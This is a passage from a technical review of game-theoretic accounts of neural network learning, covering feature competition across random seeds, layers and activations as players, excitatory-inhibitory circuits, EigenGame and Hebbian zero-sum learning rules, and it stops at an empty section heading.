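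More recent results support part of this account. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* reports that networks classifying textures rely on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predict the class better. The networks can learn the fine patterns when the training data lacks the coarse ones. But a network may still contain a feature that has no visible effect on its predictions. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined an easy digit to a harder photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. Changing the photograph had no effect on the predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest spectral components of networks trained on this task and found that the networks generally did learn features from the photographs.

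### Data or competition

Researchers disagree about how much of this to attribute to the data and how much to competition inside the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains feature choice without any contest between circuits. It treats learning as compression, so a complex feature is favored only if it shortens the description of the data enough to make up for its own longer description. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks trained on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark followed this sequence. On this account, a smaller training set can sometimes be better because it can keep a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

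In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) focus on competition. They also study modular addition, but in a network with two hidden layers and trainable, randomly initialized representations of the numbers. Each possible frequency corresponds to an arrangement of the numbers around a circle. All frequencies are present at the start, and typically three to five remain after training. Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources.

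Researchers trained 50 networks from each of 10 initial sets of number representations, with new random weights in the other layers and new training samples each time. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger before training, it survived almost every time, which is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation. But training sometimes revived frequencies whose initial strength was close to zero, so it does more than select among frequencies that start out strong.

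The frequencies also cooperate. A network reduced to one surviving circle could not do the task, but three circles together brought the loss close to zero. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other grow, and others competed.

The two studies of modular addition are compatible. Kunin and colleagues gave the frequencies very different strengths in the data, and those strengths determined the order of learning. Under the standard encoding, which marks each number with a single 1 among zeros, their formula gives all frequencies the same strength, so initial differences can determine the outcome, as they did for Ding and colleagues. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the networks also differ in other ways.

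Writers on alignment forums have taken the competition view further. One describes a trained network as an economy whose parts specialize to fill niches. Parts near the input recognize patterns, parts near the output produce responses, and others connect the two. A niche is valuable to the extent that it helps map inputs to outputs, so the data and the loss create the niches, while competition could determine which units fill them. The writer does not test the proposal's predictions.

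Others borrow from neural Darwinism, the neuroscience theory that brain development selects among existing groups of neurons, and suggest that training mostly selects circuits already present in the random initial weights. A contributor to the forum discussion *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* raises a good objection to comparing training with evolution. A mutation must be useful by itself to spread, but each training update changes many weights at once, so a change to a single weight need not be. The analogy works better for dormant units, since the utility of each depends on its own weights and not on those of other dormant units. It works less well once units are active and adjust to one another.

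### Comparing features across random seeds

To test whether the data or chance differences in the initial weights determine which features a network learns, one can train the same network on the same data from several random seeds (the numbers that determine the initial weights) and compare the features. Most should recur if the data determine them, while many should differ between runs if the initial weights do. High similarity would not rule out competition, though, because one feature may be learned so much faster than its competitors that it wins from every seed. A second experiment can test for competition by keeping the seed fixed and changing the strength of one feature in the data. If features compete, weakening one should strengthen others.

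Most recent measurements use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unmatched features were still clearly interpretable.

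In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds was lower in larger dictionaries: 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another autoencoder. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them had little effect on how well the autoencoder reproduced the model's activity.

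As a group, however, the unstable features occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, even though their individual directions differed. The same is true of the linear autoencoder at its global minima. For such features, comparing individual directions would overstate how much the random seed matters.

All three studies vary the autoencoder's seed and leave the language model unchanged. They therefore show which solution the autoencoder reaches, but they do not show whether a retrained language model would learn the same features. Testing this would require retraining the language model from several seeds and comparing both its individual features and the subspaces they span.

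## Layers as players, and activations as moves

In the chain of two units, both units choose their weights at the same time. If the second unit instead moves after the first and can see what it did, they are playing what economists call a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to an action, taking into account that a follower will observe it and give its best response.

If the first unit chooses its weight first, the second can reduce the loss to zero unless w1 is zero. Any nonzero w1 is therefore optimal for the first unit, and the origin, which is an equilibrium when both units move at once, is no longer a solution.

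The same reasoning applies to every shared loss that has a minimum. The leader minimizes the lowest loss that the follower can still reach, so together they reach a global minimum. Sequential play therefore requires far more than a zero gradient. But a leader has to know how all later layers would respond, and computing this is as hard as minimizing the loss itself.

### What each layer knows

In *Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2021) train real networks using an approximation of sequential play. The game proceeds in stages from the network's input to its output, and parallel layers at the same stage are different players. In a residual network, for example, a shortcut that carries activity past some of the layers can be a second player if it has its own weights. In a plain chain of layers, only one layer moves at each stage, so the game reduces to a single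 player that moves repeatedly. All players share the network's loss, but each also has a weight decay penalty on its own weights.

The type of solution depends on the information available to a player when it moves. Liu and colleagues match each type to a family of training methods, including their own method, DGNOpt.

| Solution | What a player knows | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The network's input | Gradient descent, RMSprop, Gauss–Newton |
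| Feedback | All activity up to its own stage | DGNOpt, non-cooperative version |
| Cooperative | The same, plus the strategies of players at its stage | DGNOpt, cooperative version |

In an open-loop equilibrium, each player commits to its weights in advance. Those weights minimize the Hamiltonian, which is the player's weight decay plus the product of its layer's output and the slopes that backpropagation computes. The gradient of the Hamiltonian is the ordinary gradient of the loss, and the standard methods differ only in how they rescale it. So when Liu and colleagues write that these methods "implicitly match" an open-loop equilibrium, they have shown that the steps agree in direction. They have not shown that training reaches an equilibrium. In the chain, the Hamiltonian is a straight line in each weight, so it has a minimum only if that line is flat. The open-loop equilibria are therefore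 the critical points again, including the origin.

In a feedback equilibrium, each player has a rule that gives its weights for any activity it might receive. The rule must be the best one from that stage onward, given that later players follow theirs. Computing such rules exactly is impractical, so DGNOpt approximates them near the current weights. A backward pass prepares the rules, and a second forward pass then updates the layers one after another:

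new weights = old weights − (k + K · δx)

Here δx is the change in the layer's input caused by updates to earlier layers. The step k is the update the layer would make if its input had not changed, and K corrects for the change.

In the chain at (0.5, 1), the formulas give k = −1 and K = 2 for the second unit. If the first unit moved to 1, δx would be 0.5, the second unit would stay at 1, and the loss would fall to zero. Under simultaneous best responses, the second unit would move to 2 and overshoot. In a full round of DGNOpt, the first unit doesn't move, because its update is computed on the assumption that the second unit will remove the whole error. The round ends at (0.5, 2), also with zero loss, whereas gradient descent with very small steps ends near (0.83, 1.20).

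The order of moves can therefore affect which of many equally good equilibria training reaches. In this example, the first unit keeps its starting weight and the last unit does all the learning. (These calculations for the chain are not in the paper.) But the approximation loses the main advantage of sequential play. An exact leader would move away from the origin, while DGNOpt stays there because k and K are both zero.

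The cooperative solution concerns players at the same stage. Take two parallel layers with one weight each, u and v, whose outputs add up. With an input of 1, a target of 1 and weight decay, the loss is

(u + v − 1)² + u² + v²

If both weights start at 0 and each player responds to the other's old weight, both move to 0.5, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.5. In the cooperative update, each player accounts for the other's planned step, and both weights move to 1/3, the joint minimum, where the loss is 1/3. This point is also the only Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so cooperation here only gets the players there faster.

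### How much the extra information helps

Liu and colleagues tested DGNOpt on image classification with residual networks and with inception networks, which contain a block of parallel layers. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The EKFAC method also uses estimates of the loss's curvature.

| Dataset and network | Best standard method | DGNOpt |
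|---|---|---|
| MNIST, residual | 98.77% (EKFAC) | 98.76% |
| SVHN, residual | 89.20% (Adam) | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 85.66% (Adam) | 85.85% |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 71.96% (Adam) | 72.24% |
| MNIST, inception | 97.96% (gradient descent) | 98.03% |
| SVHN, inception | 88.89% (EKFAC) | 88.94% |
| CIFAR-10, inception | 77.54% (EKFAC) | 77.72% |

The figures are averages over six random seeds for the residual networks and four for the inception networks. The largest gain is 0.28 percentage points, so in ordinary use the extra information made little difference to accuracy. It mattered more when the steps were very large. Gradient descent then had trouble making steady progress on the inception networks, while DGNOpt converged smoothly, as expected of a method that corrects each layer's update for the changes just made to earlier layers. DGNOpt's running time was within about 40% of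 EKFAC's.

Two further experiments suggest that what counts as a player is partly a choice about how to describe the network. For a network without parallel paths, Liu and colleagues split each layer's weights into several parts that add up to the original and treated each part as a player. Gradient descent took 3,620 steps to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one player per layer, about 2,970 with two and 5,830 with six. The network computes the same function however many parts there are, so only the update rule had changed.

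They also varied the stage to which they assigned a residual block's shortcut, which again does not change the network. On CIFAR-10, EKFAC reached 84.67% accuracy, DGNOpt with a fixed assignment 85.20%, and DGNOpt with an assignment that adapted during training 85.65%. The adaptive version chose assignments by their validation accuracy, which the other versions did not use.

These experiments measured accuracy and speed, so they don't show whether layers with more information learn different features. The chain gives some reason to expect that they do, since two rules that start from the same weights can end at different weights.

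In a later proposal, *Multi-time dynamics in neural network optimization*, Ferrara gives the layers different payoffs as well as different speeds. Each layer chooses how much learning time to take, and a layer with a large gradient takes more. He reports 40% faster convergence and accuracy gains of up to 4.5 percentage points, although in one of his comparisons the ratio of total running times is about 0.99. His proof that an equilibrium exists requires each layer's payoff to be strongly concave in that layer's weights, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The chain's ordinary loss violates this condition because it is flat in w1 when w2 is zero.

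The equilibria also depend on the payoffs. Ferrara assigns each layer an equal share of the loss plus a term for its coupling with the other layers. Without regularization and the terms for learning time, each unit's loss in the chain is 2.5p² − 2p + 0.5, where p is the product w1·w2. It is lowest at p = 0.4, where the network's own loss is 0.36. An equilibrium of this game therefore need not be a critical point of the network's own loss.

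### Running a network as a series of best responses

In an activation game, players choose outputs instead of weights, so an equilibrium is a pattern of activity for a particular input. A network with random weights has such equilibria just as a trained one does.

The rectifier is already a best response, because it solves a small minimization problem:

max(0, z) = the x ≥ 0 that minimizes (x − z)²/2

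The expression on the right is a parabola in x with its lowest point at x = z. If z is 1.5, the best permitted output is 1.5. If z is −0.5, the lowest point is negative and so not permitted, and the parabola rises from zero onward, so the best permitted output is 0. A rectifier unit's output is therefore the nonnegative number that minimizes half the squared distance to its weighted sum. Adding a term f(x) to the quantity being minimized gives other activation functions. For example, with f(x) = x²/2 and no limit on x, the best output is z/2.

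In a forward pass, the first layer responds to the input, and each later layer responds to the one before it. No layer's cost depends on the layers after it, so once the pass is complete, no layer could lower its cost by changing its activations. The network's ordinary activity is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium. For a network without loops, the game restates what the units compute and doesn't explain why they respond to one property of the input and not another.

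### Long-run outcomes

Equilibrium is less trivial when a network has loops. Djehiche and Tembine (2024), in *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria*, study a network whose output has the same size as its input. They repeatedly feed the output back as the next input, or move the input part of the way towards the output. A long-run outcome is a set of layer activations that another pass through the network would reproduce, so the process can come to rest there.

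Take two layers of one rectifier unit each:

x1 = max(0, 0.5 · x2 + 1)
x2 = max(0, 0.5 · x1)

If x2 starts at 0, x1 takes the values 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, and the activities approach x1 = 4/3 and x2 = 2/3. At this point each layer's output is the best response to the other's.

Djehiche and Tembine prove that the long-run outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game among the layers. Layer l has the cost

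fl(xl) + ½ · (distance between xl and Wl·xl−1 + bl)²

where Wl is the layer's matrix of weights, bl is a constant added to its weighted sums, and the last layer's output serves as the first layer's input. The proof replaces each layer's equation with the minimization problem that the equation solves.

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. If each trip around the loop adds 1, the activity grows forever and the game has no equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium exists, the process may not reach it. A single unit that computes max(0, 2 − x) from its own last output x has an equilibrium at 1, but if it starts at 0 it alternates between 0 and 2. If it moves only halfway to each new value, it reaches 1 in one step. Djehiche and Tembine also show that the equilibrium is unique, and that the process reaches it from any starting point, if every layer's weights shrink the distance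 between any two inputs and no activation function enlarges it.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not describe the text a language model writes, because the model normally adds one token at a time and does not feed its whole output back until nothing changes. The proof also assumes that the activation functions solve convex minimization problems of the kind shown for the rectifier. Such a solution can never fall as z rises. Several of the 40 functions on the paper's list do fall for some values of z, including the bell-shaped Gaussian and GELU, which is common in language models, so the result holds for rectifiers but not for the whole list.

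### Why three layers have no potential

In a potential game, one function must track every player's gain from changing its own action, so influence between players has to be mutual. Influence isn't mutual in a loop of three layers, where layer 1 responds to layer 3 but layer 3's objective depends on layer 2 and not on layer 1.

If all the weights are 1, the costs are ½(x1 − x3)², ½(x2 − x1)² and ½(x3 − x2)². Every activity starts at zero, and x2 stays there. Layer 1 moves to 1, then layer 3 moves to 1, then layer 1 returns to 0, then layer 3 returns to 0. The moving layer's cost changes by +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, a total of 1. All the activities are back at their starting values, so a potential would have to be too, and therefore none exists. The same argument rules one out for any longer loop, unless all the weights are zero. With two layers, each is the other's input, and a potential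 exists if the weights in the two directions match.

Djehiche and Tembine prove a different statement, about best-response potentials. This weaker kind of potential only has to identify each player's best actions, not the exact size of its gains. They state that for three or more layers, some architecture lacks even a best-response potential, which leaves open whether other architectures have one.

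They add that the equilibria are also the Stackelberg solution, since each layer reacts to the one before it. This is right for a single forward pass, where no later layer affects an earlier one's cost. In a loop it can fail. Let layer 1 output half of x2 + 1, and let layer 2 copy layer 1. The Nash equilibrium is (1, 1), where the first layer's cost, ½·x1² + ½·(x1 − x2 − 1)², is 1. If layer 1 leads and anticipates that layer 2 will copy it, it does best to output 0, at a cost of ½. (The example is not in the paper.)

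### Neurons that excite and inhibit

The best-known networks with loops are Hopfield networks, in which the connection between two neurons has the same strength in both directions. This symmetry gives the network an energy function that falls as the activity changes, and the energy is a potential for the game among the neurons. Connections between real neurons are rarely symmetric. According to Dale's law, a neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all, so if an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs.

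Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, therefore give each neuron its own energy. Activity lies between 0 and 1, and each neuron's output moves gradually towards its weighted sum of inputs, cut off at those limits. The energy of neuron i is

Ei = ½ · (1 − wii) · xi² − xi · (input from other neurons + external input)

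where wii is the neuron's weight on itself. If wii is below 1, the energy is a parabola with a lowest point, and the neuron moves towards its best response. If wii is above 1, the parabola opens downward and the best response is always 0 or 1.

The smallest such circuit has one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron. It becomes a zero-sum game after a rescaling that leaves the best responses unchanged. In this game, the excitatory neuron lowers a common function and the inhibitory neuron raises it. Betteti and colleagues show that the circuit's behavior depends mainly on the excitatory neuron's weight on itself, wEE. When wEE is below 1, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the activity reaches it from every starting point.

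Above 1, stability and equilibrium separate. In one of the paper's examples, the inhibitory neuron acts on the excitatory one with a strength of 4, receives excitation with a strength of 2.3 and inhibits itself with a strength of 0.5, while the external inputs are 1 and −0.2. If wEE is 2, the activity spirals into a stable state of about 0.30 for the excitatory neuron and 0.32 for the inhibitory one. But the excitatory neuron's own energy there is about 0.04, compared with −0.20 at full activity, so it would gain by jumping to 1. It stays because any small increase soon brings more inhibition. With these numbers the game has no Nash equilibrium at all, and best responses would cycle like those of the driver and the parking inspector. (Betteti and colleagues classify the stable state as a non-Nash equilibrium, but the energies are an independent calculation.)

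When wEE passes 2.5 in this example, the stable state disappears and the activity oscillates indefinitely. With much stronger self-excitation, the circuit can instead settle with the excitatory neuron fully active or silent, depending on where it starts.

### What competition does to the code

Inhibition also lets excitatory neurons compete without direct connections between them. In lateral inhibition, several excitatory neurons drive one inhibitory neuron, which inhibits them all in return. Consider two excitatory neurons, each with a weight of 0.5 on itself. The inhibitory neuron receives excitation with a strength of 1.5, inhibits the others with a strength of 1 and inhibits itself with a strength of 0.5. The equilibria of this circuit, which is not one of the paper's examples, are:

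| External inputs | Activity without inhibition | Activity with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 1 | 0.56 and 0.16 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0 |

Without inhibition, both neurons reach their maximum, so their activations no longer reflect the difference between their inputs. The inhibitory neuron subtracts the same amount from both, which brings them back into the range where they can differ. Each neuron then excites itself, which doubles the difference. If the inputs differ enough, only the neuron with the stronger input remains active.

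Betteti and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee for such circuits. One neuron ends fully active and the others silent if its input is at least δ and every other input is at most −δ, where δ is 1 − wEE plus the strength of inhibition. Neurons with negative inputs would be silent even without inhibition, so competition contributes little to the outcome in this range.

A column of stacked circuits can separate inputs that differ only slightly. Each layer centers the activity it receives around zero and multiplies the difference by wEE/(1 − wEE). With wEE = 0.8, the factor is 4, and a difference of 0.005 becomes 0.02, 0.08 and then 0.32, so the fourth layer can separate the two inputs if its threshold is 0.1, as in the paper's example. (By the definition of δ just given, the threshold must be at least 0.2 at this weight, but four layers are still enough.) The difference grows only if wEE is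 between 0.5 and 1. The condition stated in the paper is a value below 0.5, which would shrink the difference and contradicts the paper's own example.

In these circuits, the equilibrium describes part of the representation, because competition determines how many neurons respond to an input and how strongly. But the theory takes the weights as given and assumes that all connections of the same type are equally strong. Each excitatory neuron's preferred input depends entirely on which external input reaches it, so the features have to come from the wiring or from a learning rule, such as the Hebbian rules in the next section.

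## Separate payoffs that determine which features are learned

When the hidden units of the linear autoencoder share a loss, they can respond to any mixture of x1 and x2. If each unit has its own payoff, a unit may gain by switching away from a mixture even though the network as a whole does not gain. Several games use this idea, but not all of them assign a particular feature to each unit.

### EigenGame

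Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the principal directions of a dataset. The subspace spanned by the first few directions is enough to compress the data, but interpreting them as features requires the individual directions. *EigenGame* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) turns the problem of finding these individual directions into a game with one player for each direction.

Player i chooses a vector vi of length 1. In a network, this vector would hold the weights into a linear unit. Let C be the covariance matrix, which lists the variances of the inputs and how they vary together. The player's payoff is

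viᵀ·C·vi − Σj<i (viᵀ·C·vj)² / (vjᵀ·C·vj)

The first term of player i's payoff is the variance of its output. The second is a penalty for overlap with each player j that comes earlier in a fixed order. The penalty for player j equals the variance in player i's output that a linear prediction from player j's output would explain. Player 2's payoff therefore counts only the variance that player 1's output does not explain.

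Take the three uncorrelated inputs of the autoencoder, with variances 4, 2 and 1. Player 1 pays no penalty, so its best choice is the first axis, where it earns 4. If player 2 is at an angle θ from that axis, in the plane of the first two axes, its payoff is

4·cos²θ + 2·sin²θ − (4·cosθ)²/4 = 2·sin²θ

Player 2's payoff is highest at 90 degrees, on the second axis, where it is 2. Turning towards the third axis instead would give player 2 at most 1. Player 3 then gets 1 on the third axis and less anywhere else.

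The mixtures that a shared loss allows are no longer equilibria. If player 1 responds equally to x1 and x2, its output has a variance of 3, and responding only to x1 would raise its payoff by 1.

Gemp and colleagues prove that the first k principal directions are the unique strict Nash equilibrium of the game if the k largest variances are positive and distinct. In a strict equilibrium, any player that changes its action alone does worse. The only exception here is reversing the sign of a player's vector, which leaves its payoff unchanged. The proof takes the players in order, because player 1's best choice depends on no other player, player 2's depends only on player 1, and so on.

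The variances must be distinct because players can again learn mixtures of directions when their variances are equal. If x1 and x2 both had a variance of 4, player 1 would earn 4 for any direction in their plane. In one test, Gemp and colleagues gave ten of 50 directions the same variance, and the algorithm still found the directions with higher and lower variances.

Unlike a shared-loss game, EigenGame has no potential. To see this, start with players 1 and 2 both on the first axis. Player 2 moves to the second axis and gains 2. Player 1 follows it there and loses 2. Player 2 returns to the first axis and gains 4, and player 1 returns and gains 2. Both players are back where they started, but their gains add up to 6, whereas the changes in a potential would add up to zero. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

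### Why the players need an order

When players 1 and 2 overlap, the penalty lowers only player 2's payoff, so player 1's choice has an externality. Gemp and colleagues chose this asymmetry so that the player looking for the direction of greatest variance could find it regardless of where the other players are.

Without the order, the units in the example are again free to rotate. Suppose players 1 and 2 are each penalized for overlapping with the other. Wherever one player lies in the plane of the first two axes, the other's best response is the direction perpendicular to it, so every perpendicular pair in the plane is an equilibrium. (This calculation is also not from the paper.) Gemp and colleagues report that on a synthetic dataset with 50 directions, the algorithm without an order found at most one correctly.

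A single objective shared by all the players can also remove the rotation. Gemp and colleagues consider one in which perpendicular vectors maximize their total variance minus the squares of their overlaps. For the first two directions in the example, this objective is 6 when the vectors lie on the axes and 4 when they are 45 degrees away, so it selects the axes but not which player takes which. In the autoencoder, unequal weight decay selected both the axes and which unit took which, even though the units shared a loss. These payoffs change when the units rotate, unlike the autoencoder's ordinary loss.

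Errors by earlier players also carry over to later ones. If player 1 stops 10 degrees away from the first axis, player 2's best response is 10 degrees away from the second. Gemp and colleagues prove that the players reach any desired accuracy if they learn one after another from the full dataset, but their bound on the number of rounds grows very quickly with the number of players. The bound contains the square of a product with one factor for each player. Each factor is 16 times the largest variance, divided by the gap between that player's variance and the next. In the example, the factors for the first two players are 32 and 64.

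### Learning in parallel and in batches

The algorithm is a form of gradient ascent. In each round, a player subtracts its overlap with the earlier players from its vector and multiplies the result by the covariance matrix, which stretches it towards directions of high variance. The player takes a small step in that direction and rescales its vector to length 1. If player 1 is on the first axis and player 2 starts 45 degrees away from it, then with a step size of 0.1, player 2 is about 54 degrees away after one round and 88 degrees away after ten.

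All players can also learn at the same time, each on its own chip, as long as each sends its current vector to the players after it. The proof in the 2020 paper does not cover this version, but Gemp and colleagues expected it to work because each player's target stops changing once the earlier players have converged.

Large datasets cause a different problem, because each update can use only a small batch of examples. The penalty divides one estimate by another, and the average of such ratios over many batches is not the ratio for the whole dataset. The extreme case is a batch of one example. Player 2's output is then a single number, which is always some multiple of player 1's output, so player 1 appears to explain it perfectly. The penalty cancels the reward and player 2 never moves. Player 3 pays the penalty twice and moves in the wrong direction. (These two cases follow from the update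 formula but are not in the papers.)

Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *EigenGame Unloaded*, replaced the update with

C·vi − Σj<i (viᵀ·C·vj)·vj

which involves no division by an estimate. Averaging it over batches gives the update for the whole dataset, so several chips can process different batches for the same player and combine their results. Once the earlier players have reached their directions, the new update points the same way as the old one. Gemp and colleagues prove that all players learning in parallel from batches converge to the principal directions with probability 1 if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't say how long this takes.

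The new update is no longer the gradient of the original payoff. Gemp and colleagues constructed a payoff to match the update afterwards, by treating one copy of the player's vector as a constant during differentiation. The principal directions are again the unique Nash equilibrium, but they concede that nobody would be likely to propose this payoff without first knowing the update.

### How well it works

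On MNIST with batches of 1,024 images, the original EigenGame was competitive with Oja's algorithm, a standard method. But the gap between EigenGame and the other methods narrowed as the batches shrank. The unbiased version stayed accurate with batches as small as 32.

The largest experiment in the first paper analyzed a trained residual network with 200 layers. Gemp and colleagues recorded about 20 million activations for each of roughly 1.2 million photographs, a total of 195 terabytes, and computed the first 32 principal directions in about nine hours on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips. In the block of layers closest to the input, the later directions included filters that respond to edges. The first direction had little activity in that block and more in later ones. The network had learned these features through ordinary training, and the game only found the directions in which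 the activity varied most. The covariance matrix was too large to compute, so there was no exact answer to compare the result with.

The second paper had an exact answer for 14 billion text representations from the language model Meena, each with 2,560 numbers. Adding chips improved the unbiased algorithm but not the original. On 32 chips, the unbiased algorithm recovered 256 directions in 2 hours and 45 minutes, while computing the exact answer on a single machine took a day and a half. In another test, it found the eight groups in a network of 134,833 Facebook pages with 99.92% accuracy.

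The game is less useful on small datasets. In *Speeding up PCA with priming*, Máté and Fleuret (2021) measured how many seconds different methods took to find the first 16 directions to within 22.5 degrees. The power method finds directions one at a time by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix.

| Dataset | EigenGame | EigenGame, then exact PCA | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|
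| Synthetic, exponential decay | 4.55 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic, linear decay | 12.24 | 4.04 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 9.33 | 2.21 | 6.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.79 | 5.02 | 9.63 |
| Word counts from NIPS papers | 7.54 | 3.81 | 4.47 |

All the runs used a single graphics processor, so EigenGame could not benefit from spreading its players over many chips. For the middle column, which is more informative, Máté and Fleuret stop EigenGame early, keep only the subspace its vectors span, and compute the exact principal directions within it. This step takes little computation because the subspace is small. So once an algorithm has found the right subspace, it doesn't need a game to find the right axes within it.

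A rule of this kind can be discovered without the game. In 1989, Terence Sanger published a learning rule for linear neurons that matches the update in *EigenGame Unloaded*, except that each neuron also subtracts a term for its overlap with itself and its weight vector need not have length 1. Sanger's rule finds the principal directions but is not the gradient of any payoff. It is an example of Hebbian learning, in which a connection becomes stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together.

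### Excitation against inhibition

Two other games use Hebbian rules directly. In both, the players are types of connection instead of individual units. Excitatory connections carry inputs to a layer of neurons, and inhibitory connections link the neurons within that layer. The inhibitory connections follow an "anti-Hebbian" rule, which strengthens the inhibition between two neurons that are often active together.

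In Seung and Zung (2017), in *A correlation game for unsupervised learning yields computational interpretations of Hebbian excitation*, excitation and inhibition play a zero-sum game over the payoff

average of [ Σ Wia·xi·ua − ½·Σ Lij·(xi·xj − Dij) ] − Φ(W)

Here ua is the activity of input a and xi is the activity of neuron i. Wia is the excitatory weight from input a to neuron i, Lij is the strength of inhibition between neurons i and j, Dij is a limit on how strongly their activities may be correlated, and Φ is a penalty on the excitatory weights. For each input pattern, the neurons first settle at the nonnegative activities that maximize the payoff. Excitation then adjusts W to raise the payoff, and inhibition adjusts L to lower it.

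Roughly, excitation makes the neurons follow their inputs, and inhibition makes them differ from one another. Inhibition works like a price. While the average of xi·xj exceeds its limit, a larger Lij lowers the payoff, so inhibition between the two neurons increases until they are less often active together. If the average is below the limit, inhibition weakens. The learning rules are

change in Wia ∝ xi·ua − κ·(total excitatory weight into neuron i − ρ)

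change in Lij ∝ xi·xj − Dij

When κ is large, the second part of the rule for W keeps the total weight into each neuron close to ρ, so its incoming connections compete for a fixed amount of weight.

The details of this competition determine which features are learned. Seung and Zung let each excitatory weight vary between 0 and a maximum ω. If ρ is 2, ω is 1, and a neuron's correlations with four inputs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the best weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The neuron keeps the connections from its most strongly correlated inputs and loses the rest.

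On MNIST, 64 neurons, each with room for either 10 or 20 full-strength connections, learned features that resembled parts of digits, such as strokes. Many covered neighboring pixels, although the algorithm had no information about which pixels were neighbors. Seung and Zung expect that without competition between connections, the features would resemble whole digits. The part-like features therefore depend on the penalty and the limits on the excitatory weights, as well as on the competition between excitation and inhibition.

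There is no general guarantee that the two players converge. Seung and Zung note that the players could cycle forever, but report that this was not hard to avoid in practice. In their simulations, inhibition learned 10 to 100 times as fast as excitation.

### A zero-sum game that finds only the subspace

The second game comes from Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?* Similarity matching requires two inputs that resemble each other to produce outputs that resemble each other to the same degree. For linear neurons, Pehlevan and colleagues rewrite this objective as a contest between the feedforward weights W, which bring in the inputs, and the lateral weights L, which connect the neurons. The feedforward weights minimize, and the lateral weights maximize, the function

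−2·(average of Wx · y) + 2·(sum of squares of W) − (sum of squares of L)

where x is the input and y = L⁻¹·W·x is the activity at which the neurons settle. If only the feedforward weights were learning, every neuron would end up with the first principal direction. The lateral weights prevent this by exploiting any redundancy between the neurons.

The function is a sum of separate terms for each connection, so each connection can compute its own update from the activities of the two neurons it joins. This is why the learning rules are Hebbian and anti-Hebbian.

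The proof shows that an equilibrium is stable only if the neurons together represent the principal subspace. It doesn't determine which neuron responds to what. For the inputs with variances 4, 2 and 1, one solution has two neurons that respond to x1 and x2, with no lateral connection between them. In another, both neurons respond to equal mixtures of x1 and x2, and the lateral weight between them is 1. The function equals −20 in both cases. Opposed payoffs alone therefore don't determine individual features, because all the feedforward weights belong to one player, whose payoff doesn't distinguish one neuron from another.

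These solutions are not Nash equilibria either, at least when the two sets of weights count as two players. In the first solution, suppose that the lateral weights stay fixed and the second neuron adds a small weight of ε from x1. The function falls from −20 to −20 − 2ε², so the feedforward weights gain by changing alone. The gain disappears only when the lateral weights respond. The game therefore has the structure of a Stackelberg game in which the feedforward weights lead and the lateral weights follow. (This calculation is not in the paper, which describes the rivalry more informally.)

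This also helps explain the paper's stability condition, which limits how slowly the lateral weights may learn. The condition always holds if they learn at least as fast as the feedforward weights. With variances of 4 and 2, they can learn up to five times more slowly. In simulations that broke the condition, the weights oscillated indefinitely at a constant distance from the principal subspace. *Similarity Matching Networks* covers convergence over several time scales in more detail, and *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks* (2019) extends the same kind of contest to nonlinear units and several layers.

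### Units that avoid being predictable

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) gives each unit an opponent, a separate predictor that is trained to predict the unit's output from the outputs of the other units. The unit changes its weights to make the prediction fail. The two play a zero-sum game if the unit maximizes the same error that the predictor minimizes. The aim is to make the units' outputs statistically independent, so that each unit captures something about the input that the others do not.

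Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, one unit outputs x and another outputs x². The two outputs are uncorrelated, but a predictor given the first can compute the second exactly. Schmidhuber accordingly presents the method as able to remove nonlinear redundancy, which earlier methods could not. But independence does not always determine a unique set of features. If two independent outputs have normal distributions with equal variances, rotating them by any angle gives two outputs that are also independent.

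### An encoder that moves first

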